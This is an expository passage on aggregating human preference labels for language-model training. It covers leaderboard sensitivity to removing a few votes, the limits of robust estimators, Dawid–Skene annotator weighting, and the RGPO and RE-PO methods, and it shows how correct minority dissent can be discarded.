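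Trying every possible pair of votes would have meant about 1.65 billion refits, so they used influence functions to narrow the search. For two models with similar scores, they computed how fast the gap between the scores changes as each vote loses weight. They then dropped the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, refitted the scores exactly, and counted the order as changed only if the refit confirmed it. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that matter jointly but don't stand out individually, so the true minimum may be lower than the counts they report.

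Both votes were upsets, in which one of the two leading models lost to a far weaker one. Upsets have a large influence on a Bradley–Terry fit because, as in DPO, a label has the most influence when the model gives it a low probability. One user had asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted challenging C++ projects for a student's CV. When Huang, Shen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, its verdict differed from the user's both times. According to its comparison, the Python answer that the user preferred broke off abruptly, so that vote may well have been a mistake. The C++ vote is harder to dismiss, because a student might sincerely prefer the winning answer's chatbots and image recognition to the losing answer's memory allocators and compilers.

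Removing votes at random does far less damage. When the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. But a filter that discards surprising votes removes upsets like these first, as a redescending loss in effect would, and in a close race that can decide the winner.

MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, was much steadier. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74 per cent. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was steadier because its designers wrote 80 questions to bring out differences between models and recruited expert annotators, mostly graduate students. They did not test the two explanations separately. When language models judged the answers instead, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.67 per cent, so human expertise is probably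 not the whole explanation.

A ranking's sensitivity also depends on the gaps between scores. After the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games changed the top team, although basketball results contain no annotator error. A close contest can therefore make a ranking this sensitive without any bad labels, and the sensitivity does little harm if the two leaders are about equally good.

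### A 60–40 split with the truth on either side

Suppose that 100 annotators compare two answers, 60 choose A and 40 choose B, and the developers use an estimator that tolerates 45 per cent contamination. This tolerance does not ensure that the estimator returns the better answer. The argument has three premises:

1. The estimator receives only the labels, with no other evidence about which answer is better.
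2. Tolerating 45 per cent contamination means that if at least 55 per cent of the labels are sound and favour one answer, the estimator returns that answer whatever the other labels are.
3. A 60–40 split can arise because A is better and 40 annotators erred, or because B is better and 60 erred.

When 60 per cent of labels favour A and 40 per cent favour B, the contamination rate depends on which is better. If A is better, the rate is 40 per cent and the estimator must return A. If B is better, the estimator still returns A because the labels are the same, but the rate is 60 per cent, which the guarantee does not cover. The estimator returns the majority's answer in both cases, so the guarantee ensures a correct result only when the majority is right.

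A more robust estimator would not help, because one that tolerated 49 per cent contamination would also have to return A until the vote was nearly even. An estimator that tolerated only 30 per cent could at least report that the annotators were split.

If A and B differ only in tone and all 100 labels are sincere, there is no contamination, and the correct result is the 60–40 split.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the general form of the problem. If half of a dataset is real, and the fake half has the same distribution shifted by a large amount, nothing in the data shows which half is real. The paper proposes two solutions. The first is an algorithm that returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. For human feedback, this might mean fitting a separate reward model to each camp of raters. The second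 is to add a small set of verified data, so that the estimator no longer receives only labels.

The two approaches work together. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified data points, so a few checked comparisons might suffice to choose between two reward models. But checking cannot improve the candidates. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, and methods that chose from those lists inherited the errors.

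Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, prove that an algorithm with access to a trusted source can learn from a crowd even when 80 per cent of the workers are adversaries. Where the crowd is divided, their algorithm asks the trusted source and drops the workers who answered wrongly. It accepts the majority's answer only where the majority is too large to consist entirely of adversaries and honest workers who made mistakes. The number of questions to the trusted source does not grow with the size of the dataset. However, with 80 per cent adversaries, the theorem requires each honest worker to err less than 1.25 per cent of the time on every question. A pharmacist with a dosing table might be that accurate, but the theorem does not apply to questions of taste, because there is no correct answer for the trusted source to give.

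### When bad labels are the minority

Developers can reply that bad labels are usually in the minority, since most annotators try to do the job properly. This is a good reply if annotators make independent errors on the question and are each right more than half the time, the two conditions of the classical argument for majorities. If each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time and neither answer is favoured in advance, the 20 extra votes for A in a 60–40 split give odds of $1.5^{20}$, about 3,300 to 1, in favour of A.

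If the annotators are right only 40 per cent of the time on this question, the same split gives odds of 3,300 to 1 in favour of B. We cannot tell from the vote whether the annotators are right 60 per cent of the time and A is better, or right 40 per cent of the time and B is better, because both cases produce splits of about 60–40 for A.

A group that performs well on average can still get a particular question wrong. Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of respondents endorsed, with high confidence, the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when the capital is Harrisburg. The same people might do well on most other states, but a majority vote fails on this one, and asking more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Zeng and Shen's model therefore limits the honest workers' error rate on every item, not just on average.

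The reply is most convincing for comparisons that a careful reader can settle from the two responses alone, such as whether an answer is in the language the user asked for. Contrary labels on these comparisons come mostly from haste or spam. The reply is much weaker for questions like the one about fever medicine, where many annotators are likely to make the same mistake.

### A 2 per cent error rate inside a specialist topic

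A low error rate across a whole dataset can hide a wrong majority within one topic. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comparisons, or 2 per cent, have wrong labels, which is far below the median's breakdown point. If the errors are spread evenly, a specialist topic with 300 comparisons, such as medicine doses for children, contains about six of them. If all 200 fall within that topic, 67 per cent of its labels are wrong and the 100 correct ones look like outliers.

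Filtering can then make the topic's labels less accurate while it improves the dataset as a whole. Suppose a reward model has learned the proportions in the data, so it gives each correct label in the topic a probability of about one third, each wrong label there about two thirds, and every label elsewhere more than two thirds. The developers know that 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, so they remove the 200 least probable. This removes all 100 correct labels in the topic and 100 of the wrong ones. The remaining 9,800 labels contain 100 errors, so the overall error rate has halved to about 1 per cent, but every label left in the topic is wrong.

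The harm depends on how much the other 9,700 comparisons influence the model's scores for dosing answers. If annotators rewarded accuracy in those comparisons, the scores may match the 100 correct labels. If they rewarded fluent, reassuring prose, the scores may match the 200 wrong labels even more closely.

Some robustness guarantees assume that this situation does not occur. Charikar and colleagues note that the popular robust version of principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted entries only if they are spread evenly enough across the table.

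A random audit would probably not reveal the problem. Of 100 labels drawn from the whole dataset, about three would come from the specialist topic, and about two of those would be wrong. The auditors would correctly estimate an error rate of 2 per cent and might attribute both errors to chance. If they drew 30 labels from the specialist topic, they would find about 20 errors, provided they knew the right doses.

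## Estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement

The votes on one comparison are not enough to tell whether the majority is right. But most annotators label many comparisons, and their record on the others may indicate how much to trust them on this one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each person's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. Its example is several doctors who take the same patient's history and record different things. Two recent methods for training language models build on this idea.

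### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose at first that the developers know how often each annotator is right. If the annotators err independently and both answers are equally likely in advance, the rule that makes the fewest errors is a weighted vote, in which an annotator with accuracy $p$ has the weight

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Adding these logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds, as in the fever example.

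If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first annotator outvotes the other two whenever they disagree, so the group is right 90 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent under a simple majority vote. Outvoting the first annotator would take six people with an accuracy of 0.6. An annotator who is right half the time has weight zero, and one who is right 40 per cent of the time has weight −0.41, so their vote counts for the other answer. If everyone is equally accurate, all the weights are equal and majority voting is optimal, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves.

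Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can protect a correct minority. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example where two annotators choose category 1 and a more accurate third chooses category 2. The probability of category 1 is only 0.11, partly because category 2 is four times as common in the example. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, so category 2 would still be more likely.

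Developers could measure annotators' accuracies with test questions, but a short test gives unreliable weights. Under the log-odds formula, someone who answers three out of three questions correctly would get an infinite weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight $\hat p - \tfrac12$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers. This weight is always finite, but it gives a highly accurate annotator less influence relative to the others. It takes 12 annotators with 60 per cent accuracy to outvote one with 99 per cent accuracy under the log-odds weights, and only five under the simpler ones.

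### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Preference data rarely come with known answers, so Dawid and Skene estimate the answers and the accuracies together. They use a general method called expectation-maximisation, or EM, which here has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often their labels match the guesses.
3. Use the scores as accuracies in a weighted vote, and compute a new probability for each possible true label.
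4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A guess with a probability of 0.7 now counts as 0.7 of a match for those who chose that answer and 0.3 for those who chose the other.

The full model gives each annotator a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. For each possible true label, the matrix contains the probability of each label the annotator might record. This can distinguish a biased annotator from a careless one. If an annotator picks the first response 90 per cent of the time whichever is better, the rows of the matrix are identical and their votes have no effect on the result. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the algorithm can tell which they are.

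It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal an expert. Take the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If their errors are independent, the expert agrees with each colleague 58 per cent of the time, while the two colleagues agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. Write $e_{12}$, $e_{13}$ and $e_{23}$ for the amounts by which these three rates exceed one half. The expert's accuracy $p_1$ then satisfies

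$$\left(p_1 - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{e_{12}\,e_{13}}{2\,e_{23}} = \frac{0.08 \times 0.08}{2 \times 0.02} = 0.16,$$

which gives 0.9 if we assume that the expert is better than chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use a calculation of this kind to choose the starting point for EM, because EM can otherwise settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", takes many rounds to find this expert when it starts from majority vote. With unlimited data, the first scores are 0.82 for the expert and 0.76 for each colleague. The resulting weights are 1.52, 1.15 and 1.15, so the two colleagues together still outvote the expert. An algorithm that committed to the likelier answer in every round would never move away from majority vote. Because EM keeps the probabilities, the expert's relative weight gradually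 rises, and the expert first outvotes the colleagues at the sixth reweighting. The scores take hundreds of rounds to approach 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

The algorithm works well on tasks with a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five crowdsourced datasets with known true labels. It cut majority vote's error rate from 24 to 11 per cent for bird species and from 27 to 16 per cent for the relevance of web pages. The smallest improvement was from 20 to 17 per cent, for dog breeds.

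Part of Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote comes from identifying adversarial annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators with independent errors, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2 per cent of the true labels and majority vote 81.2 per cent. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank from 7 percentage points to about 3.

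### What the algorithm needs

The algorithm relies on annotators being right more often than chance on average. If we swap every true label for its opposite and replace every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$, the model fits the recorded labels equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in the 60–40 vote, but for a whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues' version with a single accuracy per annotator resolves it by assuming that average accuracy is above chance. If the average estimate falls below chance, the algorithm reverses all the estimates. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that when too many annotators are adversarial, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

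Each annotator must also provide enough labels. In the example with one expert, the calculation depends on distinguishing 52 per cent agreement from 50 per cent, which takes about 2,500 shared comparisons. Even when the correct answers are known, someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have an accuracy anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88, which corresponds to a weight anywhere from 0.94 to 1.99.

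The model also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item. Suppose a pharmacist is right 99 per cent of the time about doses but 60 per cent of the time about everything else, and that doses make up 5 per cent of the data. The pharmacist's overall accuracy is 62 per cent, which gives a weight of 0.49. On a dosing question the correct weight would be 4.6, enough to overrule four colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time and whose weights add up to 1.6. With the estimated weight, those four colleagues would instead overrule the pharmacist.

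Finally, the model assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators err independently given that label. Later tools such as MACE and CrowdTruth also score annotators from their agreement, while NUTMEG lets the true label differ between groups. The independence assumption matters most for valid dissent, because when it fails, accurate annotators can score lower than inaccurate ones.

### Three annotators with the same misconception

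Suppose four annotators label the same 100 comparisons. Three of them share a misconception about medicine doses, so they all get the same 20 comparisons wrong and the other 80 right. The fourth is always right.

Majority vote accepts the three annotators' answer every time, so the algorithm uses their answers as its guesses. It then scores each annotator by how often they match these guesses. The three match on all 100 comparisons and score 1, while the fourth matches on 80 and scores 0.8, though the fourth's true accuracy is 1 and the others' is 0.8. The new weighted vote still goes against the fourth annotator on all 20 disputed comparisons, so the guesses stay the same and the algorithm stops.

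Practical versions add a small count to each cell to avoid infinite weights. Adding one match and one mismatch per annotator gives weights of 4.6 for each of the three and 1.35 for the fourth. On a disputed comparison, the resulting odds in favour of the wrong answer are about 270,000 to 1.

A better starting point would not help much. If the algorithm started with a high enough score for the fourth annotator, it would settle on the right solution, scoring that person 1 and the others 0.8. However, the labels are more than $10^{43}$ times as probable under the wrong solution, because the right one requires three people to make the same 20 mistakes, which would be extremely unlikely if their errors were independent. Any method that assumes independent errors and searches for the best fit will therefore select the wrong solution, and more comparisons of the same kind would only increase that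 solution's advantage.

The example meets the other requirements, since the annotators' average accuracy is 85 per cent and each has labelled every comparison. The fourth annotator would get the same score of 0.8 even if the other three were not mistaken but shared a taste for reassuring prose, while the fourth preferred plain answers. A fifth of the fourth annotator's preferences would then be treated as mistakes.

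Human annotators can make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same difficult ones. Language models used as annotators also share mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models agree on a false claim, and found that the measured rate could exceed this limit. Under Dawid–Skene, agreement on a false claim can count as evidence that the claim is true.

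Knowing each annotator's true accuracy does not solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a three-annotator example in which a method that assumes independence uses the correct accuracies and still predicts the wrong label with near certainty. The paper also proves that adding more judges need not help. Even if every judge is better than chance, all of them may sometimes give the same wrong answer, and a method that assumes independence will treat their agreement as overwhelming evidence. The paper's alternative models how judges' votes depend on one another. With six language models as judges, it did better than the classical methods at assessing relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries.

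*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes that a bloc with correlated errors should count as roughly one vote. For the four annotators, this would turn a 3–1 vote into a 1–1 tie. The algorithm would no longer be confidently wrong, but it still could not find the right answer. If two voters agree 80 per cent of the time, one may always be right and the other right 80 per cent of the time, but their agreement doesn't show which is which. The developers would at least know which 20 comparisons to check with a pharmacist.

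### RGPO and the comparisons it drops

Huang and colleagues published Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) in July 2026. It applies Dawid–Skene to preference labels with three options: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. EM estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and a probability for each possible true preference. If a tie is most probable, RGPO drops the comparison. Otherwise, it trains the model towards the more probable winner.

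An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix, which are the probabilities of recording the correct label. RGPO uses the scores to compute the consensus measure $s$ described earlier, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. It then multiplies the comparison's loss by

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\big).$$

At the default setting of $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for full agreement, so an evenly split comparison keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one. When Huang and colleagues used $s$ itself as the weight, which gives an even split zero weight, the benefit over plain DPO disappeared on one of their main measures. They suggest that the smaller weights made training too weak.

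They tested RGPO on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, including some domain experts, and the HelpSteer2 data have 11,824. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the DPO, IPO and SimPO losses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The baselines used the same losses but gave each annotator an equal vote. The table shows each model's win rate against a GPT-4 model, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to 805 instructions. Each cell gives the baseline's win rate first, then the rate with RGPO.

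| Loss | MultiPref, Llama | MultiPref, Qwen | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55 → 38.30 | 50.82 → 51.95 | 28.78 → 31.82 | 44.34 → 46.42 |
| SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29 | 73.09 → 80.05 | 28.62 → 40.32 | 31.01 → 38.46 |
| IPO | 42.04 → 42.94 | 54.56 → 55.82 | 38.72 → 38.78 | 47.56 → 48.19 |

RGPO improved all 12 results, though some by very little. It also improved ten of 12 results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries. The Arena-Hard win rate for Llama with DPO on MultiPref rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. The largest gains, with SimPO on HelpSteer2, are partly a recovery from failed training. SimPO alone reduced Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1. The gains also depend on $\lambda$. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowered the Arena-Hard win rate for Llama with DPO on MultiPref from 46.6 to 44.3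 per cent.

Much of RGPO's effect may come from leaving out comparisons. Ties made up 12 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons with equal votes and 29 per cent with RGPO. On HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Ties are left out of training, so RGPO trains on about 19 per cent fewer MultiPref comparisons than the baseline. Huang and colleagues present its shorter training time as an efficiency gain from cleaner data, but training time also fell by about 19 per cent, so the smaller dataset is enough to explain it.

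They interpret the additional ties as ambiguous comparisons on which equal voting had forced a decision. But the annotators may not have thought the responses equally good. EM looks for three groups of comparisons that explain the labels, and the group called "tie" need not consist of comparisons that people marked as ties. If annotators often split between the two responses, EM can learn that a "true tie" produces votes for both sides. Comparisons on which people hold firm but opposite views would then end up in this group, and RGPO would discard them. Many comparisons in MultiPref could be of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39 per cent of the dataset's pairs, not counting those with only slight preferences.

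Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which removed the 4 per cent of labels that annotators themselves had marked as uncertain or as guesses. This raised DPO's Arena-Hard result from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of RGPO's gain. Such a filter has the advantage of keeping dissenting labels that annotators were confident about.

Reliability scores on MultiPref average 0.646, with a tail below 0.4. Huang and colleagues traced the tail mainly to annotators with very few labels, for whom EM could not produce a stable estimate. A low score may therefore reflect too little data about an annotator, but RGPO still treats that person as unreliable. A specialist who labels only a handful of dosing questions would be at particular risk. Averaging over the diagonal also penalises decisive annotators. Someone who always picks the better response but never marks a tie has diagonal entries of 1,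 0 and 1, and so a score of 0.67.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in the list of annotations as one annotator. Everyone whose label came first, for example, counts as "annotator 0". But *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports about 1,000 annotators, who rarely worked on the same samples, so each position mixes the labels of many people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the positions still differ systematically, with scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Some of the difference may come from the comparisons each position covers, because the later positions exist only where more people gave labels.

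For Llama with DPO, RGPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.0 points with these positions and 2.8 points with MultiPref's real identities. If knowing who was reliable were the main source of the gain, we would expect real identities to help more. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

These win rates don't measure whether the dissent that RGPO discarded was valid. Suppose it removed 1,000 careless clicks and 50 correct objections to dangerous doses. The model would probably write better answers to general instructions, and a benchmark with few dosing questions would show the improvement but not the loss. Testing whether the dissent was valid would require sampling the overruled labels, checking the factual ones against outside evidence, and asking the annotators again about the rest.

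### RE-PO and the model as an extra voter

RGPO compares annotators with one another. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, compare each label with the predictions of the model in training, so their method can work even if every comparison has only one label. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice and $\eta$ the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

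$$w = \frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta + (1-q)(1-\eta)}.$$

For DPO, where $g$ is the model's log-odds for the recorded choice, this is the same as

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = g + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The second term is the log-odds weight of Nitzan and Paroush. The model counts as one more voter, weighted by its own margin. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so RE-PO treats that annotator's label as more likely wrong than right when the model gives it a probability below 10 per cent.

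RE-PO trains the model on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight $w$, and its opposite, with weight $1-w$. It then moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability, $\eta$, towards the average $w$ of their labels in the current batch. The net pull towards the recorded choice is $w - q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for that choice. This pull stays positive as long as $\eta$ is above one half and $w$ is up to date. It becomes very weak for labels to which the model assigns a low probability, as with a redescending loss. Cao and colleagues say that a noisy label's effect changes direction when $w$ is near zero, but the pull reverses only for annotators with a reliability below one half.

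RE-PO can downweight correct labels because it judges them by the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. In the example of the four annotators, let each start with a reliability of 0.9. DPO begins with $q = 0.5$ for every label, so RE-PO at first gives every label the same weight, and three wrong labels outweigh one correct label on each of the 20 disputed comparisons. As the model moves towards the majority, $w$ falls for the fourth annotator's labels on these comparisons. This lowers that annotator's estimated reliability, which reduces the weight of their labels further. If the model comes to give the other three annotators' answers a probability of 98 per cent on every comparison, the reliability estimates settle at 1 for each of them and 0.81 for the fourth, nearly the same as under Dawid–Skene. RE-PO then gives each of the fourth annotator's 20 correct objections an 8 per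 cent chance of being right.

With SimPO, the margin depends directly on the probability the model assigns to each response, so it favors some responses over others from the start of training. If the model assigns higher probability to fluent text, it will initially rate annotators who prefer a clumsy but safe answer as less reliable.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers an annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments, which used models that already followed instructions well. They also added random noise to copies of a dataset and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. Random noise does not contain a shared misconception, so this test could not trigger the failure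 they acknowledge.

The main RE-PO experiments used data without annotator identities and treated all labels as the work of one virtual annotator, so the reliability is just an estimate of the overall error rate. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO improved all eight combinations of four losses and two models. The largest gain in length-controlled win rate was for Mistral-7B with DPO, from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent, compared with 28.1 for robust DPO and 30.1 for Hölder-DPO. That gain was achieved with a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates of only about 31 per cent.

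Cao and colleagues then used MultiPref, where each of the 227 annotators could have their own score. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama and from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral. Most annotators ended with a reliability close to 1, but some had much lower scores, even when scores started at 0.99. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but the scores measure conflict with the model's developing preferences, which could come from carelessness, expertise that the model lacks, or a stable difference in taste. As with RGPO, the higher win rates do not show which of these explains the low scores.

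Two labels that Cao and colleagues examined do look like mistakes. One prompt asked only for the number of a topic category. The preferred response gave the right number but then added a long series of invented problems, some with wrong answers, while the rejected response gave the right number and two short sentences of explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7 per cent chance that this label was correct. The other prompt asked for a phrase from a sentence. The preferred response rambled in the same way, and the estimate was 1.1 per cent. Anyone who reads the two examples can see the problem with these labels, but not everyone would notice a dangerous dose in a fluent answer.

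## What preference labels alone can reveal about disagreement

Dawid–Skene and RE-PO treat conflict between labels as error because they assume that every comparison has one right answer. Without that assumption, labels may also conflict because annotators answer partly at random, hold firm but opposite views, or have no preference and click something because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these explanations the labels can rule out.

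### Three quantities behind a 60–40 split

They take one comparison at a time and suppose that each annotator has stable tendencies on it. On any occasion an annotator prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, perhaps because the answers seem equally good or impossible to compare. Count these responses as +1, −1 and 0. Let $m$ be an annotator's average response over many imagined occasions, and $a$ the chance that the annotator has no preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

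- The average direction $\mu$ is the mean of $m$ across annotators.
- Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ across annotators.
- The indifferent share $\alpha$ is the mean of $a$.

An annotator who always prefers A has $m = 1$, and one who prefers A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise has $m = 0.2$. If all annotators have the same tendency, $\tau$ is zero, however often their labels conflict.

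Most interfaces force a choice, and Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators with no preference then toss a fair coin. The share of labels for A is therefore $(1+\mu)/2$, so a 60–40 split gives $\mu = 0.2$. It does not determine $\tau$ or $\alpha$, which can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^2 + \tau + \alpha \le 1.$$

The first limit holds because an annotator contributes nothing to the average direction when indifferent, so $|m|$ is at most $1-a$. The second holds because $m^2$ is at most $|m|$, and the mean of $m^2$ is $\mu^2 + \tau$. For a 60–40 split, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.8 and $\tau$ anything up to $0.96 - \alpha$. Here are four populations that all produce it:

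| Population | τ | α | Same person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time, at random | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0.96 | 0 | 0% |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick A 40% of the time | 0.16 | 0 | 40% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% |

Collecting more labels of the same kind, one from each of many anonymous annotators, does not help a developer tell the first population from the second. In both populations, each label is for A with probability 0.6, independently of the others, so any given dataset is as likely under one population as under the other. A test that returns "firm views" 30 per cent of the time for the second population therefore also does so 30 per cent of the time for the first. The two error rates of any such test add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50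 per cent or more, which is no better than a coin toss.

The same argument applies to any weight that a training method computes from anonymous labels alone. At its default setting, the Hölder-DPO loss pushes a 60–40 comparison towards certainty for A, which exaggerates a slight lean that everyone shares in the first population and erases the settled view of 40 per cent of the annotators in the second. No adjustment to the loss can produce one result without risking the other, because the labels are the same in both cases.

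Assuming that undecided annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin is optimistic. If they favour one side, for instance by picking the longer response, the labels do not even determine $\mu$. A 60–40 split for A could come from a population in which 40 per cent prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the undecided 60 per cent choose A because it is longer. Shuffling the order of the responses removes a bias towards the first one listed, but not a bias towards length.

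### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person the same question more than once can distinguish the first two populations in the table. Two labels from different people differ with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, which is 48 per cent for any 60–40 split. For two labels from the same person, the probability is $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$, which is lower by $\tau/2$.

If each person answers at random, choosing A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise, one person asked twice gives different answers 48 per cent of the time. Two different people disagree at the same rate, so the gap is zero. If 60 per cent of people always say A and 40 per cent always say B, nobody changes their answer, so the gap is 48 percentage points and $\tau$ is 0.96.

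This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's tendencies, which is false if people remember what they said. Suppose everyone answers at random with the 60 per cent lean, but half of them repeat their first answer from memory. One person's answers then differ only 24 per cent of the time, and the estimate of $\tau$ is 0.48 when the true value is 0. Learning causes the opposite error, because an annotator who looks up the correct dose between the two questions and switches sides will appear to have answered at random.

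### Adding an abstain option

Developers cannot distinguish the third population in the table from the fourth by repeating questions, since one person's answers differ 40 per cent of the time in both. They could do so by adding an abstain button, which 80 per cent of the fourth population would press and nobody in the third would. The button alone would not distinguish the first population from the second, because nobody in either would press it. Developers need both repeated questions and abstentions to determine all three quantities.

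Abstentions also guard against the bias towards longer answers. Undecided annotators who always click the longer answer give the same label each time a question is repeated, so repetition alone would make their views look firm. A single abstain button still combines ties, refusals and answers that people find impossible to compare. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons reveal the share of each, and that repeating the question with abstention allowed shows whether the same people keep abstaining.

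### How many repeats it takes

Ten repeats are enough to separate the two extreme populations. If everyone answers at random with a 60 per cent lean towards one option, the chance that all ten people repeat their first answer is about 1 in 700. Telling the third population from the first is harder, because their rates of changed answers are close, at 40 and 48 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 20 per cent miss rate would need about 300 repeats.

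Saravanan and colleagues give a more general guarantee for a rule that sorts questions into three groups. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developers should ask for richer feedback. If $\alpha$ is low but $\tau$ is above a threshold, they should personalise the model's answers, and if both are low, they should treat the disagreement as noise. Suppose there are $Q$ questions, the true values all lie at least $\Gamma$ from the thresholds, and the developers accept a probability $\delta$ of any mistake. Then for each question it is enough to collect

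$$\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta} \text{ repeated pairs}, \qquad \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta} \text{ ordinary labels}, \qquad \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta} \text{ labels with an abstain option}.$$

For one question with $\Gamma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 ordinary labels and 240 labels with an abstain option. These numbers are cautious upper limits, but HelpSteer3-Preference has only three to five labels per comparison. With so few, the simplest estimate of $\tau$ is also biased. With five ordinary labels on a 60–40 question, it is too low by 0.19 on average, although Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction.

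Developers could instead pool many comparisons on one topic, because the average gap between the two disagreement rates is still half the average $\tau$. A few hundred repeats might then show whether disagreement about a topic such as tone is mostly persistent, but they would not show which comparisons it affects.

All of Saravanan and colleagues' experiments use simulated annotators. In the main one, 360 questions are split equally among the three groups, with matching values of $\mu$ across them. A rule with only anonymous labels can do no better than treat everything as noise, which is correct for a third of the questions. With 512 ordinary labels per question and at most 64 repeats and 64 abstention-enabled labels, the full rule reliably identifies all three groups. The simulated annotators choose by a fair coin toss when undecided and never remember an earlier answer. The experiments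 therefore confirm the algebra but provide no evidence that real annotators behave this way.

### What pairs miss when there are three answers

*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) shows that comparing responses two at a time hides another kind of disagreement. Suppose people rank a blunt, a neutral and a gentle answer. In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In another, half the people rank them blunt, neutral, gentle, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, although only the second has two opposed camps.

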